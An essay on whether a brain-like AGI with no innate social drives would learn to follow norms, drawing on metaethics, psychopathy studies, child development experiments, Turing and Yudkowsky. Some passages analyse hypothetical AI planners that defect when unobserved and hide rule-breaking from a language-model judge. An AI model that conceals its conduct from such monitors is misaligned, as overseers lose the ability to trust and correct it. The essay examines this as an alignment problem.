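Byrnes asks what somebody with no innate social drives would learn from seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and expects to get it there, that he has it a few minutes later, and that his queuing bothers nobody. The observer now knows how to queue, but would want to only as a way of getting ice cream, if they already like it. Byrnes says that everything the observer has learned is an "is" rather than an "ought". Watching Ahmed teaches the observer much more than watching water run off a cliff would,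 but it gives them no more desire to copy what they see.

Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't give a learner a reason to follow the norm, because it is only more descriptive knowledge. Hunters, for example, work out what an animal wants so that they can kill it. The older Nicaraguan signers eventually came to understand false belief. An observer with that understanding could use it to explain to Ahmed that he is in the wrong queue, or to trick him out of his place in the right one.

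Most people react to Ahmed differently. They might feel sorry for him because he looks sad, or decide that this is an embarrassing time to be seen buying ice cream. Byrnes thinks this is because people have an innate motivation to fit in and follow norms, which adds a bit of "ought" to whatever they observe. He thinks an observer without social drives is the natural default, but people see such an observer as a strange exception because their own observations so reliably come with an "ought".

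### Two planners in a queue

Suppose, for example, that two planners share one world model. Ice cream is worth 10 to each of them, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1. The queue takes five minutes. Both know that anyone who pushes in has a 10% chance of a penalty of 20, perhaps because the seller bans them for the summer.

For the selfish planner, which has no social drives, queuing scores 10 − 5 = 5 and pushing in scores 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, so it pushes in. The social planner has a drive that subtracts 6 for the thought of other people's disapproval. This lowers its score for pushing in to 2, so it queues. If the seller stops banning people, pushing in scores 10 for the selfish planner but only 4 for the social planner, which still queues.

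| | Queue | Push in, 10% risk of penalty | Push in, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish planner | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Social planner | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Further reading can change what the selfish planner does. Pushing in scores less than 5 when the risk is above 25%, so the planner might queue if it read in the news that the seller had hired a guard. It might also read that people let you through if you say your child is waiting at the front. However many books it read on the ethics of queuing, it would only get better at estimating who will object and what they will do about it, because reading them would not add a term to the sum for the objection itself.

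The social planner gets more from the same library, because its drive depends on what it believes people disapprove of. If it reads that people in this town gladly let anyone with a small child go first, and it has a child with it, it expects no disapproval, so the penalty disappears and it goes to the front. In another town it would learn another rule and follow that. The drive sets the penalty at 6, and the world model determines which conduct incurs it.

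Reading can't change the penalty of 6, though, and that penalty isn't always enough to stop the social planner from pushing in. Waiting in a nine-minute queue scores only 1, while pushing in at the usual 10% risk scores 2. Whether the penalty applies when nobody would ever find out depends on how engineers design the drive. If the drive responds only to disapproval that the planner expects to meet, pushing in secretly carries no penalty. If it responds to the thought of what people would say if they knew, the penalty still applies.

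The sum also leaves out learning from reward. In Byrnes's theory, a selfish planner that kept getting banned might come to find the thought of pushing in unpleasant, at least for a while. But that change would come from experiencing the bans, not from anything it had read.

Byrnes also thinks people wrongly assume that an agent that follows norms in the 95% of situations where doing so benefits it will follow them in the other 5%. Suppose a guard stands by the ice-cream van on 95% of days, chosen at random, and raises the risk of a penalty to 50%. On those days pushing in scores 0, so the selfish planner queues, but on the other days it pushes in. Someone who watched it for a week would have a 70% chance of never seeing it push in.

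### Can a moral judgement motivate by itself?

All this assumes that a belief about right and wrong is like any other belief and motivates action only when combined with a desire. Philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) starts from the fact that people's moral judgements typically motivate them, at least to some degree, and the dispute is over why they do.

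*Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* defines internalism as the view that anyone who makes a genuine normative judgement must be motivated to act accordingly. Externalists think that a person can sincerely make the judgement without being motivated at all. Internalism allows a stronger motive to override this one, so a man who thinks he ought to queue but guiltily pushes in is not a counterexample.

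The best argument for internalism is that people's motives closely follow changes in their moral judgments. Suppose a woman intends to vote for a party because she thinks its policies are just. A friend convinces her that the other party's policies are the just ones, and she then wants to vote for that party, though the friend argued only about which policies are just. An externalist can reply that she already had a standing desire to do whatever is right. The philosopher Michael Smith, who makes roughly this argument for internalism, objects that the reply makes good people sound peculiar, as if they cared about doing what is right and not about the people the policies affect.

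Externalists point to people who judge that they should do something but aren't moved to do it. Someone in a severe depression may still believe that she should visit her sick brother, and give the same reasons she would have given a month ago, but feel no motivation to go. An internalist has to say that she no longer really believes it, or that by "should" she now means only what other people would say she should do. That seems strained, because she hasn't changed her mind about her brother.

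Many externalists also accept the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. The belief that there is an ice-cream van round the corner sends someone who wants ice cream towards it and someone on a diet the other way. This theory is hard to reconcile with the view that moral judgements are beliefs that motivate by themselves. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that externalists give up the claim that moral judgements motivate by themselves, while other philosophers give up the Humean theory. Michael Huemer rejects the Humean theory in *Moral Motivation*, where he argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that can move us independently of our desires.

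Brain research hasn't settled the matter. It might show that a desire comes before every normal action, but *Moral judgment and motivation* (May, 2012) points out that many of Hume's opponents already accept this. They can say that the voter's judgement came first and produced her desire. To refute them, the evidence would have to show that the desire must come before the judgement.

Internalism alone wouldn't make the selfish planner queue, because it changes only how we describe the planner. If the planner says that pushing in is wrong and then pushes in without a qualm, an internalist will conclude that it never made a moral judgement and was only reporting what people think.

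Only Huemer's view would matter here, because if understanding a moral reason can create a motive, a clever enough reader might reason its way into queuing. Byrnes's learner has no obvious way to do this, since the valence of its thoughts comes from innate drives and past reward. Byrnes could say that the idea of justice already had positive valence for the voter, and that her friend only led her to connect it with the other party. That would also explain why the same argument would fail on the selfish planner, for which "just" is only a label people use. This explanation fits the case well, and I think most Humeans would agree, but it assumes that the voter cared about justice before the evening began.

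### People who seem to know and not care

If some people understand norms as well as anyone and still don't feel bound by them, then a human brain can know a norm without being motivated to follow it. The usual candidates are people with psychopathy, a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. In *The Mask of Sanity*, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared one such patient to a colour-blind man who can "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands". Sackris writes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that many philosophers have since taken it as established that psychopaths can't make real moral judgements. But people born blind know quite a lot about colour, so the comparison may suggest less ignorance than Cleckley intended.

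Much of the case that psychopaths don't understand moral norms goes back to a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Blair, which tested whether they could tell moral rules from conventional ones. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes Blair's participants as psychiatric admissions with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder. The psychopaths in this small sample had trouble with the distinction. Blair and others attributed this to a lack of empathy, on the theory that people who don't feel for victims can't see what makes hitting different from talking.

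However, *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) explains that the psychopaths made an odd mistake. They treated conventional rules as if they were moral ones, tending to say that no transgression was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. They may have been confused, or they may have been trying to impress the people who decide when patients can leave.

Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to avoid this problem by making 109 prisoners choose which kind of wrong each act was, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some individual components of psychopathy did, as did unrelated factors such as IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This is a better test than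 Blair's, with a much larger sample, but its conclusion is weaker than the claim that psychopaths do know.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) make the more confident claim in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In some dilemmas, a person could save several lives by harming someone at a distance, for example by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley. In others, he had to do the harm by hand, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge. All three groups were less willing to do the harm by hand, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They also asked the men how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, not to steal, and so on. The psychopaths' average score was 276, against 286 for the healthy men and 290 for the other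 offenders, a difference that could easily be chance.

Fourteen psychopaths are too few to show that there is no difference, because comparing them with 35 other people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, around 0.9 standard deviations or more. Another limitation is that participants answered "Would you" questions, which aren't quite the same as asking whether an act is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports that the two kinds of question can get different results.

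Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. These effects are small, and psychopathy would account for less than 3% of the variation in answers. Even the 0.16 correlation is hard to interpret as ignorance of moral norms, because willingness to sacrifice one person for several was counted as unusual, and many moral philosophers share that willingness.

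Standard dilemmas may still miss what psychopaths fail to grasp. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that such dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked members of the public about causing others distress, those with stronger psychopathic traits did judge differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) used an online study to separate knowing a norm from holding it. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that psychopathy is related to both this knowledge and people's own standards.

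"Knows but doesn't care" is roughly right about what psychopaths know, though their knowledge has some gaps that may matter. The evidence that they don't care is less independent than it looks, because clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly by a lack of remorse and empathy. Some psychopaths may also care a little but have poor self-control. Psychopaths are also an imperfect model of an observer without social drives. More than half of those in Cima and colleagues' study had a diagnosis of narcissistic or antisocial personality disorder, and narcissists usually care a good deal about being admired.

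The studies are relevant to brain-like AGI mainly because they show that a human brain can have fairly normal knowledge of norms but unusually weak motivation to follow them. The knowledge therefore probably doesn't produce the motivation automatically.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a version of this argument in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligent AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still not do it. Its makers have to write its goals at the start, when they don't fully understand human values themselves, and the AI will keep following their mistaken goals even after it understands those values perfectly. Telling it to adopt better goals later doesn't help, because that instruction also has to be coded before the AI understands what "better"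 means. Byrnes's engineers have the same problem when they try to reward kindness in a learner that has no concept of it yet.

Ten years later, GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His claim was about specifying human values, which means producing a function that anyone can consult to find out how good an outcome is. He expressly denied claiming that MIRI had once expected AIs to have trouble understanding human values, though readers often took him to mean that. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or keep quiet, but GPT-4 gives its verdict when asked, about as reliably as an ordinary person. Barnett thought MIRI had expected even that to be hard, and he quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in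 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett agreed that getting an AI to care about the verdicts was a separate problem, and he did not say that GPT-4 had solved it.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He cared about the complexity of human values because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, and good predictions don't put them there. Another critic said that a program could just as easily phone a random number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would think this solved the problem. The joke seems a little unfair to Barnett, since a program can consult a language model millions of times during training and can't do that with strangers on the phone.

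Another commenter doubted that predicting and preferring were so distinct in GPT-4, where predicting what people want and doing it are "basically the same thing". That fairly describes imitative learning, but not a brain-like AGI, which could predict that people would disapprove of pushing in and still do it.

Barnett's point applies better, because the engineers could use a language model as a judge. It could read reports of what the selfish planner does, and 6 could be subtracted from the planner's score each time the judge finds its conduct unfair. The reward function would then respond to something close to the human concept of fairness, without anyone having to define it in code. But the penalty would depend on the judge's verdict, so the planner would again score 8 if it pushed in and hid this from the judge. What the planner had itself read would help it work out how to hide it.

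## How do children come to hold the norms around them?

Children often mind when someone breaks a norm, even if it doesn't affect them. A selfish planner in a queue would have no reason to mind if one stranger behind it cut in front of another. Researchers have tried to find out how early children start to mind such things, mostly by having a puppet do something wrong.

### Telling off a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught made-up games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. In a game called daxing, players used a bat to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in by itself, and made clear that this was a mistake. After the child's turn, a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, then tipped the board. Each child also saw versions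 with other objects where the experimenter had presented both actions as equally good, so Max broke no rule.

The three-year-olds often corrected Max with remarks like "No! It does not go like this!" when he made a mistake, and rarely when he didn't. The two-year-olds also intervened more when he made a mistake, but mostly by giving orders such as "Take the stick!" If they had said this only because they liked the stick, they would have said it equally often whether or not he made a mistake.

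Another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. They threw one block like a die and, if it came up blue, put another block through a hole in a wall. Max ignored the game and built something. The children protested if he had said he would play, but mostly left him alone if he had said he would rather build. The average difference in protest was about one and a half times its standard deviation across children, which is large. Two-year-olds, tested with a simpler game, showed a difference about a third of that size. So by three, children know that a game's rules apply only to people playing it, and they will enforce those rules even though they lose nothing when someone breaks them.

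The children had already learned that they could correct Max, because he had made practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool, in three warm-up tasks. Those who intervened more in the warm-up also protested more later, with a correlation of 0.46. A shy child may have noticed a later mistake and said nothing.

Later experiments used less prompting. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, left out phrases such as "this is the way it goes", and children still treated the new actions as things a person could do wrongly. In a 2016 experiment by Marco Schmidt and others, which Paulus and Schmidt cite in *The early development of the normative mind*, three-year-olds inferred a rule from very little evidence, such as seeing somebody do something on purpose once. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) add that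 two- and three-year-olds grasp the unspoken rules of pretend games. Infants show signs of this too. In Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello's *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others* (2019), they learned a simple game from one adult and then corrected people who played it differently. Byrnes thinks that people add a bit of "ought" to whatever they observe, and these children seem to do it after very little observation.

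Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much such protests can reveal about a child's understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* also objects that the rules that define a game are not social norms. This objection has some force. When Max says he will dax and then builds, he isn't doing what he said he would, and a child can notice that just from knowing what "dax" means. Someone who pushes into a queue, by contrast, wrongs the people behind. But noticing a mismatch doesn't explain why children speak up about it, since the selfish planner would notice it too and say nothing.

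### Copying steps that do nothing

A child who corrects a puppet wants other people to follow the rule, but might still break it when nobody is looking. Experiments on copying come closer to testing whether children follow rules when unobserved.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 three- and four-year-olds at Scottish nurseries. To show them how to get a reward out of a box, a person poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. Every participant had several tries with an opaque box and several with a clear one, in which they could see a barrier that kept a stick in the top hole from reaching the reward. The table gives the median percentage of pokes that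 went into the top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step until they could see that it was useless. Those that started with the clear box hardly copied it. The children copied it with either box. Children in a pilot study had said that the game was about copying, so in the real experiment the researcher told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, said that she wouldn't be able to see them, and left the room. A hidden camera filmed them. The children typically reset the box before calling her in, which removed any visible sign of what they had done.

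A selfish learner can have good reason to copy a useless step. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the extra step takes 0.2 worth of effort, and the learner gets only one try. Copying is worthwhile if the chance that the step matters is above 2%, and with an opaque box the chance must seem higher than that. With a clear box the chance drops to almost nothing, so the learner stops copying the step. The chimpanzees behaved roughly like this, but the children kept copying it.

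Children may copy unnecessary steps because they misunderstand the object. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children who watch an adult do something on purpose automatically take every step to be part of how the object works. In their experiment, as described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Question authority*, children aged three to five first opened easy puzzle boxes while an adult suggested silly ways of doing it, and they soon learned to ignore the suggestions. With harder puzzles they went back to following the adult, even though the researchers had told them to leave out any silly steps. Many turned a wire cage halfway round unnecessarily before taking out a toy turtle. If Lyons and colleagues are right, these children had a false belief about the puzzle, and their copying is poor evidence that they were following a norm. Keupp, Behne and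 Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival view, that children think everyone ought to follow the same steps and that anyone who skips one has made a mistake.

People copy useless steps more as they get older, even though they understand objects better, so false beliefs about the objects can't be the whole explanation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children familiar objects, which they were unlikely to misunderstand, and found that copying increased between the ages of five and eight. Adults copy useless steps even more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, most children and adults at a zoo copied the useless steps after seeing a stranger open a clear puzzle box once. The stranger taught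 them nothing and walked away, and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

The zoo result fits poorly with the view of the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who connects this kind of copying with teaching. In *Innateness in Mind*, he reports that children in very different cultures copy every step if the adult first makes eye contact or calls them by name, and otherwise copy only the steps that matter. But the stranger at the zoo gave no such signal, and the older children in Marsh and colleagues' study copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact.

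Misunderstanding probably explains some of the youngest children's copying, but much of the rest seems to come from wanting to do things the way other people do them, which a selfish learner would not want. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, children kept copying in private, though three-year-olds may not have believed the researcher when she said she couldn't see them.

### Learning without lessons

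Most of the children in these experiments came from places where adults often sit down with a child and demonstrate things. The anthropologist David Lancy, who has compared childhood across many societies, finds that children in most of them learn more by watching and joining in than from teaching. A girl might learn to look after a baby by tagging along with her older sisters. Adults may still help without formally teaching. Carruthers points out that they tend to slow down or exaggerate their movements when a learner is watching.

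This is encouraging for what a brain-like AGI could know, because it could watch far more of human life than any child does. But it makes the child's motives more important, because if nobody makes the girl pay attention or practise, she has to want to. A machine that didn't want to be like the sisters could watch them for years and learn exactly how they look after a baby, as Byrnes's observer learns how Ahmed queues, without ever feeling that it ought to help.

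### How much of the motive is innate?

In 2006 Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people have an innate system for norms. As Carruthers describes the idea, the system identifies the group's norms, stores them, brings them to mind when they apply, and makes people want to follow them and to punish those who don't. The culture supplies the content, so the same system can sustain a norm of sharing food or one of sacrificing children. Carruthers thinks evolution favoured people who valued norms for their own sake, because those who merely go along with a norm are more likely to break it when tempted, and others can often tell that they don't mean it.

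Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, trace the motive to follow norms to the need for partners. If people can choose whom they hunt or raise children with, they benefit from being well thought of. Following even arbitrary customs helps, because a partner who does what you expect is easier to work with. Nettle and Heintz distinguish learning what others expect from being motivated to live up to it, and they think evolution supplied the motivation. On their theory, as on Sripada and Stich's, a learner without the innate motivation could learn all the norms but would follow them only when it benefited from doing so.

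The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks evolution supplied much less. In her view, general-purpose learning and culture build many of the abilities that others regard as innate, including imitation and understanding other minds, and she has questioned whether people inherit any special machinery for norms. According to *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, though, the innate "starting kit" in her theory includes social motivation and tolerance of other people. A machine without social drives would lack part of that kit, so her theory gives no reason to expect it to turn out like a child.

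### Learning to like approval

Children may acquire the social motivation too. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* explains how a child might come to value approval without any innate liking for it. A pleased parent tends to bring food, warmth and a gentle touch, while an angry one may be unpleasantly loud. The child's general learning picks up these correlations very early, and in time the parent's pleasure feels good in itself. Parents can then use approval to teach many other things, and a scolding can teach a child to avoid poisonous mushrooms much more safely than eating one would.

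This theory is most useful to engineers who don't want to write social drives into the reward function. A machine that cared only about charging its battery might learn to value the approval of whoever charged it, but problems would arise once it no longer depended on them.

Suppose such an upbringing has left the selfish planner from the ice-cream queue with a penalty of 6 for disapproval, the same as the social planner's. Pushing in now scores 8 − 6 = 2, so it queues, which scores 5. Then it starts charging its own battery, and disapproval no longer affects its supply. Each time someone disapproves of it and nothing bad follows, the penalty shrinks by a tenth. After seven such occasions the penalty is 6 × 0.9⁷, or about 2.9. Pushing in then scores 5.1, so the planner stops queuing. The social planner's penalty doesn't shrink this way, because its reward function makes disapproval itself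 unpleasant every time.

Learned values don't always fade so readily. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe an experiment in which rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with a drug that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the signal, so they didn't value it only as a way to get sugar water. Carruthers adds that when an animal stops responding to a learned reward, it has usually learned that the old value doesn't apply in the current situation, rather than lost the value, and the response can return at once if the original reward does. This is only partly reassuring, because a planner that has learned that disapproval doesn't matter in a particular situation will still push in.

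### Wanting what other people want

Rigoli and Lennon study how culture changes what people want for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. One way is through the process seen in the rats, where something that reliably comes before a reward or punishment takes on a value of its own. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience could come to value obedience like this. He could also learn to value it by seeing the lord punish a neighbour or by hearing a story about such a punishment.

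A learner without social drives could learn from its own punishments and, to some extent, from other people's, which are evidence of what might happen to it. But Rigoli and Lennon also describe "imitative incentive learning", in which people work out what others are after and start to want it themselves. This is much closer to absorbing a value from one's surroundings. People are more likely to imitate someone who resembles them, is good at the task or has high status, so Rigoli and Lennon suspect that serfs picked up their values more from other serfs than from nobles, who seemed too different.

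Rigoli and Lennon's main evidence is an experiment with children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve the children's performance. After they watched other children receive discs, it did. Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that the others wanted discs, and so came to want them too. But the children may have guessed they could swap the discs for something later, in which case they had only learned a fact about discs. Rigoli and Lennon raise a similar doubt about someone who copies an admired person's haircut, who might really like the haircut or might only want to be liked.

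Even if the children did want the discs for their own sake, a learner without social drives might not have come to want them. Rigoli and Lennon attribute this kind of learning to a human propensity to imitate, and they know of no evidence for it in other animals, although all mammals can learn to value things that come before a reward. Nobody has made a systematic comparison, but if other mammals can't learn this way, a brain that learns from reward doesn't automatically pick up other people's wants.

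### Can believing that something is bad make it feel bad?

Carruthers's theory is the most serious challenge to the idea that a brain-like learner could know a norm perfectly without being motivated to follow it. He thinks people have an innate mechanism through which their beliefs about a thing change how good or bad it feels. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour. If the same mechanism applies to conduct, a child who hears that lying is bad will start to feel bad about lying, and other people's disapproval can then strengthen the feeling.

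A machine with this mechanism might read that breaking promises is bad and come to dislike breaking them, without any reward or social drives. But believing that breaking a promise is wrong differs from expecting to enjoy an expensive wine. The wine drinker is predicting their own pleasure, and the prediction helps to bring it about. A person can believe that breaking a promise is wrong without predicting that it will feel bad. The selfish planner could know that everyone calls it wrong, expect to feel fine, and feel fine. Carruthers gets from that belief to a prediction of feeling bad by treating "you must not do this" as "it would be bad to do this", but "bad" can mean either unpleasant or wrong.

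An experiment with made-up groups of people supports him better. Children who heard statements like "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" showed matching attitudes on a test of implicit attitudes. The statements weren't about the children's own pleasure. But these children presumably had ordinary social drives, and may have taken on the attitudes partly because they wanted to agree with the speaker.

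Carruthers thinks the mechanism may well be unique to humans. He also doubts that it is a by-product of intelligence, because he knows of no evidence that more intelligent people respond more strongly to placebos. If he is right on both points, engineers who copied only the brain's general learning methods wouldn't reproduce the mechanism. They would have to find out how it works and build it in. That might or might not be easier than building social drives.

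### Could children absorb kindness without reward?

The reader who brought up Heyes under *Foom & Doom 2* went further than any of these theories, suggesting that children might absorb kindness without any reward. Byrnes replied that people everywhere know they could be unkind, so being kind is a choice they make according to what they want, all things considered.

Cooperating may not really be a choice in a fully cooperative game, because everyone wins or loses together, so even a selfish player cooperates. Kindness matters when people's interests conflict, as they do in a queue.

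The idea of absorption is more plausible for conventions than for norms like sharing. Rakoczy and colleagues mention older studies in which young children tended to wrongly answer questions such as whether cows could have been called horses. They suggest that children may understand that a practice has rules before they understand that the rules could have been different. A child who can't imagine calling a cow anything else doesn't need a motive to call it a cow. But three-year-olds know they could grab a toy instead of sharing it, so they need a motive to share.

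Byrnes is right that kindness needs a motive, but this doesn't explain where the motive comes from. Early imitation might still help to create social drives, as the reader last suggested. The theory that children learn to value approval develops a similar idea in more detail, but it depends on reward from the beginning, because the parent's smile matters to the baby only after it has come with milk and warmth. Carruthers's theory comes closest to absorption without reward, but it needs an innate mechanism that turns beliefs into feelings. None of these theories gives much reason to expect a learner with neither suitable rewards nor such a mechanism to become kind just by living among kind people.

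It is much harder to tell whether children are born liking approval or learn to like it. By 18 months, the youngest age in the puppet and game experiments, a child has already had thousands of smiles and scoldings. Chimpanzees are a partial test, since they learn from reward as people do but presumably have different social drives. Horner and Whiten cite a study in which chimpanzees raised by humans imitated new actions more than those raised by their mothers, so upbringing affects how much they copy. However, Nettle and Heintz know of no evidence that chimpanzees disapprove of those who depart from the group's customs. Chimpanzees also lack language, so we can't attribute this difference from people to their drives alone. Children who turn out differently after much the same upbringing may be better evidence.

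## Is a good upbringing enough without the right innate drives?

If two children can respond differently to the same parents, a machine's character may also depend on what is built into it before its upbringing. That is a difficulty for the idea of raising a machine like a child, which is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty people would need about fifty years to write the program by hand, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program.

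Turing had already designed a machine to learn from reward. As Proudfoot (2017) describes it, a "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the machine's program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. By 1950 he thought the machine would also need "unemotional" channels, such as language, because a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little each time. For example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

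His example of such a channel is a teacher who says "Do your homework now." The machine stores the fact that the teacher said this, combines it with a stored belief that everything the teacher says is true, and infers that it must do its homework. Turing specifies that the machine is built so that any well-established command starts the corresponding action. Without that rule, the machine would store what its teacher wanted but not act on it. So his notebook contains an important mechanism, a built-in disposition to obey.

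Turing wanted to make a machine intelligent by educating it. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that education is also the best hope of making one safe. An AGI would keep learning in a world nobody can fully predict, so its makers couldn't prove from the design alone how it would behave. But it would start out ignorant and fairly harmless, and during that time they could give it any education they wanted. They could keep it away from dangerous skills and teach it the risks of aggression, the importance of relationships and, more generally, what to value.

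A harmless early stage would be useful whether or not the lessons worked, since developers could watch the system and stop if they disliked what they saw. But choosing the lessons doesn't give developers control over what the system learns from them. The selfish planner from the ice-cream queue, taught about the risks of aggression, would learn when aggression is risky. Bieger and colleagues say that experience shapes a system's "original motivations" and mention another researcher's proposal for a drive towards cooperation, but they don't specify which original motivations their curriculum requires.

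### The lever and the ship

Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) attacks the idea of raising an AI in a loving family. Its title comes from a half-remembered television plot. Space travellers capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, and they take the lever that makes it do so back to their own ship, where it works just as well. It shouldn't work there, because everything the lever controlled is still on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are a lever of this kind. We notice parents because they vary, but we overlook whatever in a child responds to them because every child we meet has it.

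Yudkowsky supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also has to sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur. An onlooker may still attribute the coat entirely to the cold. Similarly, a child who becomes kind if its parents are kind needs more innate machinery than one who would be kind regardless. Yudkowsky concludes that programmers who can't make an AI unconditionally kind certainly can't make one that becomes kind through a kind upbringing. If they build an AI that only maximizes paperclips, it will still do so even if loving parents raise it.

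Yudkowsky's comparison with fur doesn't hold for learning in general. A program that can learn any language it hears may be much shorter than one with all of French written into it. A language model's training rule is also simple, yet the trained model continues polite text politely and rude text rudely without anyone having programmed either response. So a simple program that learns by imitation can pick up much of its conduct from its environment. Yudkowsky's argument works better against a brain-like AGI. Living with kind parents would improve its predictions of what kind parents do, but whether it became kind would depend on how its reward function responded to them.

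He also points out that learners don't always copy their surroundings. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of fragmentary languages end up speaking a full one, much as the younger pupils at the Nicaraguan school turned the older pupils' signs into a full language. Even if engineers built a machine that responded to its upbringing, it might not respond the way the people raising it hoped.

### A chimpanzee in the family

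One way to test this is to give different learners the same upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their son Donald. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) traces the idea to reports of children found living in the wild, most of whom failed to adapt to human society. Nobody could tell whether living in the wild had damaged these children or whether their parents had abandoned them because something was already wrong. Leaving a normal child in the jungle to find out would have been outrageous, so the Kelloggs brought an ape into a home instead.

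Gua was seven and a half months old and Donald was ten months, according to *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, and the Kelloggs bathed, dressed, fed and talked to them alike. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they also tested the pair twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for nine months. Among other things, they counted the words and phrases each responded to distinctively. The last row below comes from Isegoria's *Ape and Child* (2006).

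| Time since start | Gua | Donald |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 | 2 |
| 4 months | 14 | 8 |
| 5 months | 21 | 20 |
| 6 months | 28 | 32 |
| 9 months | 95 | 107 |

Gua also learned prohibitions. One day she tore a strip of paper from around the cork of a water bottle, and Winthrop Kellogg said "No, no" and took it from her. She did it twice more, and resisted him less each time. When she went back a fourth time, he said "No, no" again, and she stopped before touching the paper and turned away whimpering. The Kelloggs found her more obedient than Donald, and an observer judging by their manners that summer might have expected her to turn out better.

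Gua, the chimpanzee, never learned to speak. For several months Kellogg held her on his lap every day and slowly repeated "papa", sometimes moving her lips for her, but without success. She never even babbled, though Donald, the human child, did so constantly. Donald was also the keener imitator of the two, and he copied Gua. WGBH's *What are the planet's real talking chimps and gorillas saying* (2017) quotes the Kelloggs' report that when Gua barked at the sight of an orange, Donald would usually take up the call.

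The experiment involved only one chimpanzee and one boy, and it ended while both were still infants. Chimpanzees develop faster, which probably explains Gua's early lead. She had also spent her first seven months elsewhere. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* says that raising apes in human homes reduces, to varying extents, the differences between their past experience and children's. Gua's special lessons in saying "papa" show how hard it is to treat an ape and a child identically.

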